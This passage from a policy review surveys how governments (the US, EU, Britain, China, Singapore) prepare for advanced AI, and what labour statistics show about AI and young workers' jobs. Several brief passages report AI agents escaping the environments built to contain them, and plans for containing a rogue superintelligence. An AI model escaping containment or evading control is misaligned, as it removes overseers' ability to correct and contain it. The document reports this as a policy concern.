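Sarma and his co-authors propose different triggers for different government policies, based on the evidence relevant to each. Security measures would depend on what models have been shown to do and whether those capabilities change the risk. For example, a model that finds software flaws poses a greater risk if attackers can exploit those flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Workforce measures would start once effects on jobs and productivity had been observed. Spending on innovation would continue regardless of forecasts.

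They also suggest two signs that should make planners doubt that AGI is far away. The first is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and the second is AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Neither sign would trigger a particular measure unless a government attached policies to it, which the White House failed to do with its AI milestones in 2016. The first sign looked some way off in October 2026, when OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of much shorter research tasks.

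The second is harder to check. AI companies have the best data on how much of their research they have automated, but they may not want to share figures that could bring regulation or help competitors. Sarma and colleagues propose common measurements and agreements to share them. Even an evaluator with access to the data may be unable to publish the evidence, as METR found at Anthropic.

Workers could wait a long time between the trigger and the help. Suppose employers begin replacing customer-service staff in January. The losses might be clear in official statistics by the summer, Congress might pass a benefit the following spring, and state offices might start paying it that autumn. A family that lost its income in January would have waited more than a year and a half. Sarma and colleagues accept that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s, and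 want officials to track several indicators in real time. That would provide evidence sooner, but Congress and the state offices would still take as long to act.

Congress could avoid most of the delay by passing the benefit in advance and tying the start of payments to a published statistic, an approach that proposals for displaced workers took up in 2026. It could also use two triggers. Evidence that AI could do a large share of office work would start the slow administrative preparation, such as upgrading state unemployment offices' computers, which would help the states even if no job losses followed. Payments would start only after actual job losses.

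Lawmakers would have to name the statistic and the agency that reports it. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block action, as they have in climate negotiations.

### Building capacity and leaving the rules open

Others want the government to acquire the staff, information and legal authority to regulate AI before it decides which rules to impose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a forum at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025, where about 80 people from government, industry and research discussed such measures. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, attended. The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a moratorium on uncontrollable systems, co-hosted and funded the forum, but participants mostly agreed on milder "no-regrets"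 steps.

They wanted to define AGI by what it could do in practice. One speaker described it as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, and another as a system able to "automate the process of automation". Most doubted that a Manhattan Project would work for AI, because private companies do most of the research and much of it is open. The federation later suggested a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from many agencies. The hub would collect reports of threats, plan for emergencies and organise exercises, but would not control AI development.

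CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, recommended giving the lead to an existing body, CAISI. It set out three capacities:

- To know what is happening, the government would fund CAISI properly, get more information from developers and protect whistleblowers at AI companies.
- To change policy quickly, a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would prepare for particular scenarios and report regularly to Congress.
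- To respond to incidents, agencies would rehearse with companies, review what went wrong afterwards and discuss good practice with other countries, including adversaries.

The think tank argued against waiting for firm evidence of harm because safeguards take time to develop. It added that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power. It also wanted officials to draft a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. The plan would be more useful if it specified what counted as failure, such as a leading company refusing to submit a model.

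*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) is the fullest defence of this approach. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow. They want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate well later. Bullock (2026) contrasts this with "permissionless innovation", which would limit governments to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards, and with the precautionary principle, which would require developers to prove their models safe first.

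The case rests on five assumptions. Transformative AI might arrive within about ten years. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Nobody yet knows how it will develop or how best to govern it. It will eventually need some governance because of its military uses. And institutions take so long to build that governments cannot wait until the uncertainty is resolved. Supporters of a moratorium would reject the second assumption, at least for superintelligence, while someone who thought governments could hire experts quickly might reject the last.

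Winter and Bullock would start with reporting rules for developers, whistleblower protection, government testing of models before release, security standards for model weights and legal definitions that officials can update. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and taxpayers to bear most of the cost. That is more plausible for reporting than for compulsory testing, which could delay a release. They also argue that the stakes are high enough to justify almost any measure that slightly improves the odds. The same reasoning could justify the strict rules they oppose, if those rules improved the odds too. They therefore need to show that strict early rules would do more harm than good, which the high stakes alone don't establish.

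### The risk that preparation replaces action

AI companies may welcome a strategy that puts off binding rules. Bullock faced this concern on a Future of Life Institute podcast, along with doubts about political will and the danger of concentrating power. The worry has some support, since by mid-2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon's committee on future AI existed.

Winter and Bullock can answer that their programme includes legal duties from the start, and that a government without staff or information could not enforce strict rules anyway. They think optimists and pessimists should agree to build the capacity even if they disagree about how to use it. But this leaves the harder disagreement until a crisis, when there may be least time to resolve it. A law that set out in advance which findings would trigger which restrictions would answer the objection better, but it would give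 up some of the flexibility Winter and Bullock value.

Governments could also misuse the powers they prepare. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest plans for isolating or destroying a data centre and, if necessary, shutting down the internet to stop a rogue superintelligence. A president could use the same powers to silence opponents. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want checks to prevent any leader or faction from taking control of advanced AI, and CNAS's proposed reports to Congress would provide some oversight. Having no prepared powers might not be safer, because a government could fall back on broad older laws in an emergency. A narrow power that expires quickly and needs a court's approval would probably be harder to abuse.

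Mengesha and colleagues include a stricter safeguard among their decision rules, under which a government could prepare only capabilities whose use requires its own money and effort but endangers no one else. It could still rehearse, appoint lead agencies and stockpile medicines, but not prepare to shut down the internet, even for the rogue system that Cass-Beggs and da Mota have in mind.

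## December 2025 to November 2026: preparation in Europe, Britain, China and Singapore

American exercises and proposals mostly begin with a security crisis or the race against China. The European Union worries more about depending on AI that foreign governments could withhold. Britain has concentrated on finding out what frontier models can do, while China has focused on spreading AI through its economy under close state supervision. Singapore gives more weight to helping individual workers adjust.

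### The case for a European AGI plan

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument that Europe is unprepared. Their report, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, published jointly by RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. After reviewing about 300 publications, they think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had already predicted faster progress. She told a 2025 budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that she now expected it in 2026.

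Negele and his co-authors ask whether European governments understand what is happening in AI, whether they have the resources or leverage to influence it, and whether they have a coherent strategy. On the first question, they compare the EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The AI Office has much stronger legal powers, but its starting budget of €46 million was less than half of AISI's initial £100 million. It also hires more slowly and has no role in defence or national security, which belong to the member states. France has linked several existing bodies into a national evaluation institute, while Germany has AI units in many ministries but no equivalent institute.

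European models were 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones. Europe had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and EU start-ups attracted 6 per cent of AI venture funding. Europe has leverage through ASML, a Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips, and through its market, which American developers will need if the cost of training keeps rising. The EU could make access to its market conditional on continued access to the best models. But the United States could retaliate by restricting advanced chips, which would quickly hold back AI development in Europe.

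The EU's strategy was ambitious, but its means of carrying it out were limited. It planned five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 500,000 advanced chips in total, while OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025. The EU's InvestAI programme aimed to mobilise €200 billion, of which only about €7 billion was new public money. Decisions on tax and the budget need unanimity among member states, so one government can delay them, as Hungary did when it vetoed €18 billion in aid for Ukraine. Harmonising social security also needs unanimity, which would make it hard to create a common European benefit for displaced workers.

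Negele and colleagues therefore want von der Leyen to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report". Its lead author would have technical credibility and the highest political standing, and could pay experts several times normal EU salaries. The author would finish within about six months and present the report to the EU's national leaders. It would answer three questions:

- How can Europe gain economically from AGI while remaining sovereign? The author would have to decide which uses require AI under full European control and which could rely on foreign suppliers.
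- How can institutions and societies cope with rapid change? This includes support for displaced workers, new sources of tax if income from labour shrinks, and triggers for faster decisions, such as models that work unaided on month-long tasks.
- How can Europe help to keep international relations stable? One possibility is to develop technology that would let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

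The researchers propose starting with a report modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. That seems a strange first step if time is short, because a year after Draghi's report appeared, the EU had fully carried out only 43 of its 383 recommendations. The researchers argue that mistakes would be expensive, since a change in AI techniques could make hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres wasteful, and that AGI would affect so many areas of policy that separate plans could conflict. These are good reasons to study large investments first, but weaker reasons to delay hiring. The researchers think Europe has the experts it needs to follow AI closely but lacks the political will to employ them. The Commission could expand the AI Office before the report is finished.

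### What the Commission has taken up

By the end of November 2026, there was no clear public sign that von der Leyen had commissioned the AGI report, but the Commission had acted on some of the weaknesses the report was meant to address.

The most powerful tool is the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither CAISI nor AISI has comparable powers. But the Act excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes, and it probably would not cover a model that an American laboratory used only for its own research in the United States.

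In July 2026 the Commission added an action plan on AI and cybersecurity, with €200 million from two EU programmes for research and digital technology. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026) reports that the Commission will support a European capability to evaluate models independently before release, which is due to start work in 2027. The EU's cybersecurity agency is helping to write criteria for deciding which authorities, researchers and companies may use advanced models for defence. These measures would address part of the gap in understanding, though mainly for cyberattacks.

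In her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September, von der Leyen said that self-improving AI should slow down and cited cases of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaping the environments built to contain them. She promised to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models and giving early warning, and said she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) points out that her measures against AI-enabled hacking amounted to partnerships and a meeting. She also promised more computing power and support for start-ups, but gave no figures for either.

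The closest thing to the proposed report was a blueprint that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, delivered on 30 November. He had been due to report in March 2027 but presented early recommendations because AI was advancing so fast. According to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026), he proposed six initiatives for sectors from health to defence and four for the underlying technology, each with a goal for 2030. By then, 7 per cent of Europeans would use driverless vehicles and every member state would have an "AI-native" army. Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity would rise from less than 5 per cent to 15 per cent. Even if the world's capacity only doubled by 2030, Europe would need at least six times its current capacity to reach that share.

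Von der Leyen presented the blueprint as a response to Europe's dependence on foreign AI, which she warned would let other powers control its progress, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. In TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*, she recalls that the United States restricted foreign access to its most advanced models in June 2026 and that China proposed export controls on model weights in October. Europe may also have fallen further behind in developing models. Negele and his co-authors counted three notable European models in 2024, excluding Google DeepMind's, against 40 American and 15 Chinese ones. Snabe's figures for 2025 were two European, 59 American and 35 Chinese, though the two counts may use different criteria.

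Snabe's work resembles the AGI Preparedness Report in its speed and its direct link to the president, but it mostly addresses only the question of economic gain and sovereignty. None of the ten initiatives is for people who lose their jobs. Human flourishing appears in the document's underlying principles, as listed in StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare a inteligenței*: AI should preserve human autonomy, produce shared prosperity and serve people. The health initiative, which aims to prevent disease, does the most to put those principles into practice.

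The blueprint does not bind the Commission, which will review progress in March 2027. Von der Leyen estimated that technological sovereignty, from rare earths to AI applications, will require about €500 billion in investment. She expects private investors to provide most of it, and much of the plan will be unfunded if they decline.

### Britain: expertise without a frontier law

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models, researches safeguards and advises the government. One of its teams studies the main uncertainties about AI's direction, tracks warning signs and briefs senior decision-makers. If a new model were much better than earlier ones at finding software flaws, AISI could tell ministers how much better it was and whether safeguards seemed to work. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on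 evaluations of more than 30 systems.

AISI's funding is large by the standards of such bodies, and the government pledged a further £240 million in 2025. Negele and colleagues cite an informal estimate that at least 300 people in AISI and its parent department work on understanding AI and making AI policy. The department also has a Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million to strengthen Britain's position in AI. But AISI has no statutory power to make developers submit models or delay releases, so its access to models depends on agreements with them.

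Emergency planning has advanced separately. In 2026 the government's National Capabilities Assessment examined all 23 emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, included a "red team" to look for weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI still fits badly into this system because the national risk register classes it as a long-term influence on other risks rather than a possible sudden crisis. The government's *AI Scenarios 2030* focuses on describing five possible worlds rather than what officials would have to do in them. Every crisis the researchers collected fitted at least two of those worlds, so planners could use the government's scenarios to work out which capabilities they lacked.

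In a crisis, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that lapse after 30 days. These might cover shutting down computing centres if a rogue system endangered lives, but ministers would still need another way to find out where the system was running.

On work, the government has mostly offered training and monitored the labour market. In January 2026 it created an AI and the Future of Work Unit to track AI's effects on jobs and coordinate policy across departments, with advice from business, unions and academics. It also expanded a programme with industry that aims to give 10 million workers basic AI skills by 2030. This training can help office workers use chatbots well, but it helps less if their employers no longer need people to do their jobs. The unit cannot pay benefits or stop redundancies.

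Britain has made the least progress on legislation. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Ministers do not have to accept the committee's recommendations. A comprehensive bill would take longer to write than a short one giving AISI the right to test frontier models before release, but the short bill would leave out many of the harms that concern the committee.

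### China: AI everywhere, under supervision

China's central programme is "AI Plus", which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, government and international cooperation. It aims for more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to adopt new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The programme directs ministries and provinces but does not itself place legal duties on private companies. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, coordinates the ministries and provinces. A separate national AI investment fund, set up in January 2025, has capital of about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion.

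Negele and colleagues observe that Chinese officials talk less than American officials about winning an AI race and more about economic benefits. But China's leaders have considered AGI. The record of an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, mentions it. A government can promote AI adoption and pursue AGI at the same time, so the emphasis on adoption is weak evidence about what Chinese laboratories or the armed forces are trying to build.

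China's national emergency response plan of February 2025 includes AI security among the risks that authorities must prepare for. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) records that the chair of a high-level meeting in Shanghai repeated this call in July 2026 and also called for international mechanisms for managing crises. Including AI in a general plan gives officials a reason to prepare, but it does not show whether they can detect a rogue system or whether a company would promptly report an embarrassing failure.

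China has more binding rules for AI than Britain. The Chinese rules cover generative AI offered to the public, labels on AI-made content and, since July 2026, services that imitate people. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks. Regulators can order companies to correct or suspend a service. But the generative AI rules exclude systems that developers have not offered to the public, even though a dangerous model could cause harm while still in the laboratory.

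AI Plus tells officials to assess the risk that AI applications pose to jobs and to steer innovation towards uses that create work. This is unusual because it concerns which technology people develop, whereas most governments only help workers after AI has affected their jobs. The instruction would be stronger if it included a required assessment method or a consequence for failing an assessment. In January 2026 the labour ministry said it would prepare a policy document on AI and employment.

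Existing labour law offers some protection. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a map-data worker whose employer had dismissed him after automating his work. Arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business choice, not the kind of unforeseeable change that allows an employer to end a contract. The ruling may influence other arbitrators but does not bind them. It could make employers try harder to move staff into other jobs, but it does not protect graduates whom they decide not to hire.

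### Singapore: adjustment first

Singapore supports workers directly. Since May 2024, every citizen aged 40 or over has had a S$4,000 credit for approved training under SkillsFuture, the national programme for adult education. Those who take certain full-time courses can also receive half their previous income, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to 24 months. Many people in mid-career need this allowance as well as the credit because they cannot afford to stop earning while they study.

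Another scheme, introduced in April 2025, pays people who have lost their jobs involuntarily up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. Payments start at S$1,500 and fall to S$750. Recipients must have earned an average of S$5,000 a month or less and must take part in activities such as applying for jobs or training.

Suppose a 45-year-old bookkeeper earning S$4,500 a month loses her job to an AI system. She could first receive job-search payments. If she then began an eligible full-time course, she could receive a training allowance of half her old pay, or S$2,250 a month, for up to 24 months, a total of S$54,000. She would not have to prove that AI caused the loss, which avoids a dispute with officials and her former employer. An accountant earning S$7,000 a month could receive the training allowance but not the job-search payments, although AI may threaten that job as much.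 Foreign workers, a large part of Singapore's labour force, cannot receive either.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's February 2026 budget tied these measures more closely to AI. It created a National AI Council chaired by Wong, offered six months' free use of premium AI tools to citizens who take selected courses, and let companies deduct 400 per cent of their AI spending from taxable income, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year. It also announced a merger of the agencies for training and job placement, which could prevent one agency from training people for work that the other cannot find. The tax deduction may speed up the worker displacement that the other measures are meant to soften, though the cap limits its value to large employers.

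Most of this is voluntary support, not regulation. However, employers with at least ten staff must notify the Ministry of Manpower when they make anyone redundant, which gives officials early information about job losses. Singapore has no general AI law. It addresses frontier risk through voluntary guidance, testing and research diplomacy, including the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 agreement among researchers on priorities for AI safety. The workforce measures are worth having even if AI causes little disruption, because they would also help in an ordinary recession. But if AI took over most office work, two years of allowance would only postpone the loss of income.

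### Measuring readiness for frontier risks

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published a comparison of how prepared 24 countries are for risks from frontier models, agents and robots outside military use. Its 130 yes-or-no questions form 22 indicators in six areas: institutions, technical safety, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and cooperation. The researchers used public evidence up to 31 August 2026 and looked back to January 2024 for records of action, such as investigations or exercises.

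Each country receives a tier on every indicator, from S (the highest) to D. The tiers depend on particular combinations of answers rather than the number of yeses. For incident reporting, a country gets an A if it has an official channel for reports, a legal duty to use it, and a published record of officials receiving or handling a specific AI incident. A country with the channel and the duty but no published record gets a B, which makes this a better test of preparation than a count of laws.

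Tiers S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements". Countries reached them in 51 per cent of the assessments for institutions, but in only 34 per cent for technical safety and 27 per cent for accountability. Sixteen of the 24 countries had such arrangements for setting standards, but only six had them for incident reporting and five for controlling how AI is deployed. The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones, two groups whose results were similar to each other.

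The assessment gives countries tiers on each indicator but no overall scores, and it warns against reading the results as a ranking. The criteria explain some likely differences between countries. Britain cannot reach tier S for laws, however good AISI's testing is, because it has no general AI law in force. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the AI Act, although their own institutions differ greatly.

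The best results may partly reflect how easy the criteria are to meet on paper. A country can reach tier A for standards by publishing some, joining the international committee that writes them and having a standardisation plan. But tier A for deployment control requires that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with excellent powers that it has not needed to use can get at most a B. A privacy regulator's order against a chatbot may count in another country's favour, though it is poor evidence that officials could contain a rogue model.

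Relying on public evidence also favours open governments. The researchers record "no" when they find nothing, so secret exercises and classified plans do not count. Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions, though a University of Cambridge researcher co-led the programme and the contributors came from many countries. Outsiders can use the published criteria to check any one indicator for bias, but repeating the whole assessment would take a great deal of work.

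The World Internet Conference lists employment among the areas where harm is building up, but none of the 22 indicators measures support for people who lose work to AI. Singapore's training allowances would therefore add almost nothing to its results. The table compares the four governments more broadly. Its amounts cover different periods and purposes, so they do not show which government spends most.

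| Government | Lead strand | Lead agency | Main binding instruments | Funded programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Security, chiefly as independence from foreign AI | European Commission, including its AI Office | AI Act | About €7 billion in new public money for InvestAI; €200 million for AI and cybersecurity |
| Britain | Security, through testing and expertise | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, including AISI | No law specific to frontier models | £100 million at first and £240 million more for AISI; up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit |
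| China | Economic adoption, with state security controls | National Development and Reform Commission for AI Plus; Cyberspace Administration for AI services | Rules on generative AI, labelling and human-like services; Cybersecurity Law | National AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan |
| Singapore | Work and income | Ministries of manpower and education | Compulsory notice of redundancies; no general AI law | Training credit of S$4,000; training allowance of up to S$3,000 a month; job-search payments of up to S$6,000 |

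## August 2025 to autumn 2026: what labour statistics show and the bills to improve them

A government that plans to help workers once job losses appear needs a way to detect those losses. By autumn 2026 American economists had found no sign of mass unemployment from AI, but they disagreed about young people starting office careers. One group found a large and growing shortfall of jobs, while another found no unusual unemployment. Both can be right, because the first measured jobs and the second measured unemployment.

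### How researchers look for an effect

No official American statistic counts the jobs that AI has replaced. Researchers instead score each occupation's exposure to AI, follow employment in payroll or survey data, and compare workers in more exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones.

Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors developed a widely used score of occupations' exposure to AI. For each task on an occupation's official list, they judged whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is roughly the average of its task scores, so a job with ten equally important tasks, four scoring 1 and four scoring 0.5, has an exposure of 0.6.

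A high score doesn't predict whether jobs will disappear. If AI halves the time it takes to prepare a tax return, an accounting firm might need fewer accountants, or it might cut its prices and win more customers. Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring actual use, though only among that company's users. It counts the tasks people bring to Claude and separates those they hand over entirely from those they do with the model's help.

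The comparison group stands in for what would have happened without AI. A recession that hurts all occupations equally would not distort the result, but anything other than AI that hurts exposed occupations more than others would distort it. Office jobs have had several such shocks since 2020.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and have since updated. It uses anonymous records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The study follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorts occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI.

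From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers in the more exposed occupations at the start, there were about 89 at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other occupations. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The 19 per cent does not measure job losses, and separations, which include both resignations and layoffs, fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

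Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth.

The headline figure has changed partly because the method changed. The first version gave 13 per cent and a later one 16 per cent, both after adjusting for shocks to particular firms. The simpler comparison that the economists now prefer would have given 15 per cent in July 2025, so the figure rose by four percentage points over the next 11 months when measured the same way.

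The best evidence that AI played a part is that employment growth differed with how AI was used. Among workers aged 22 to 25, growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of AI use that replaces human work. This link weakened steadily with age. AI use that assists workers was not linked to job losses, and among workers over 40 it was linked to slightly faster employment growth.

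The pandemic complicates the comparison, because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and some of the later decline was a return to normal. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and then fell by about 30, to 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if the decline were only a return to normal, it would have ended in late 2022.

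Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halves, from 18 points to 9, and is only weakly significant. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, and adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's real effect. But the pandemic may also have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the unadjusted gap overstates AI's effect.

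ADP's customers are also not typical of American employers. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. The 19 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country, but a more believable one for these industries, which many graduates hope to join.

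Government payroll records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The records group workers by industry rather than occupation, so a bank's security guards are assigned the same exposure as its analysts.

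### No jump in graduate unemployment

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Unemployment in this group runs nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so they compared June–August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years.

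Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports that unemployment among young US graduates was 7.3 per cent in 2026, within the range from 6.3 per cent in 2022 to 7.8 per cent in 2024. The rate did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching, the rate was nearly two points higher, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

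These results make a sudden collapse in graduate employment unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. The household survey includes few people of any one age in any one occupation, and the Stanford economists found its figures for such groups very noisy. Comparing young people with and without degrees could also hide damage that AI did to both groups. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) found that employment losses in exposed occupations fell on young workers without degrees, while the number of graduates in those occupations rose. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies workers' pay and conditions, notes that unemployment has risen for both groups and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. A weak job market is the simpler explanation, but AI could have produced the same pattern.

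Following an individual worker resolves most of the apparent conflict with the payroll evidence. A graduate who can't find work as a junior programmer and takes a warehouse job is missing from the exposed payrolls but is not unemployed. If she returns to university, she drops out of Fairlie and Wu's group. If she keeps looking, the survey counts her as unemployed, but it classifies unemployed people by their last job, so someone seeking her first job does not appear under programming. This may help explain why the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) found that unemployment since 2022 had risen slightly less in the most exposed occupations (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed (0.85).

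The ADP figures support this account. Total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. Neither study followed individuals, so they cannot show how many people took worse-paid work or left a career they had trained for.

Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect on new graduates to be detectable. They expect that later graduates could fare worse if AI use keeps growing.

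### Is remote work the real cause?

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that studies of occupations exposed to AI may have attributed the effects of working from home to AI. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners they seldom meet, so firms with remote staff have a reason to prefer experienced people. Largely the same jobs are exposed to both AI and remote work. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match.

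Even if remote work caused the whole decline in junior hiring, a study that measured only AI exposure would find an effect. If a given increase in remote-work exposure lowered the junior share of new hires by 5 points, the estimated AI effect would be roughly 0.77 × 5, or 3.9 points. Likewise, a real AI effect would appear in a study that measured only remote work.

Lambert and Schindler therefore analysed both measures together, using 243 million records of new hires from online CVs and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. A two-standard-deviation rise in either measure, considered alone, predicted a fall of around 5 points in the junior share of hires. When the analysis included both, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that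 had actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

The timing supports part of this argument. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Harvard economist David Deming notes that the junior share began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. AI chatbots therefore can't have started the decline, though they may have prolonged it. As his title suggests, remote work may also have made it easier to adopt AI, because work reorganised so that people can do it from anywhere may be easier to automate.

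The Stanford economists get a different result from their ADP payroll data. Adjusting for remote work only narrows their gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 15. Exposed occupations also did worse among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When the economists followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The two data sets differ in the firms they cover, and the Stanford economists identify juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler use the position and the worker's history. Nobody has yet shown which difference explains the disagreement.

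If remote work is the main cause of the lost hiring, firms could recover much of it through better supervision and more days in the office. Lambert and Schindler accept that more drastic remedies would be necessary if AI were the main cause, and they do not claim to have ruled out large effects from AI after 2025.

### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau asks firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Only 3.7 per cent reported using it in September 2023, according to the think tank Employ America. AI tools had therefore probably not directly replaced many workers by then, though firms may also stop hiring because they expect to need fewer people later. The bureau has since broadened its question, so the early figure is not comparable with recent ones. Over eight months in which the question did not change, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent, according to figures that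 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026.

These figures are shares of firms, so a bank with 50,000 staff counts the same as a café. They also don't distinguish a firm that occasionally uses a chatbot to draft emails from one that has automated its customer service.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't does not solve the problem of exposure scores, because a growing firm can afford both more software and more staff. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, said that the firms spending most on AI subscriptions were also hiring most, according to Infobae, but this doesn't show that AI creates jobs. The Stanford economists cannot compare firms this way because ADP conceals firms' names in the data they use. They compared states instead, and found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had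 fallen furthest, by about 19 per cent, in the states that use Claude most.

### What the national rate can miss

Suppose an exposed group makes up 1 per cent of American employment and loses 19 per cent of its jobs. With about 163 million people in work, the group has 1.63 million members and loses about 310,000 jobs. If all those people became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.18 percentage points, given a labour force of about 170 million. Official statisticians can barely distinguish a monthly change of that size from sampling error. If some of the 310,000 found other work or stopped looking, the rate would rise even less.

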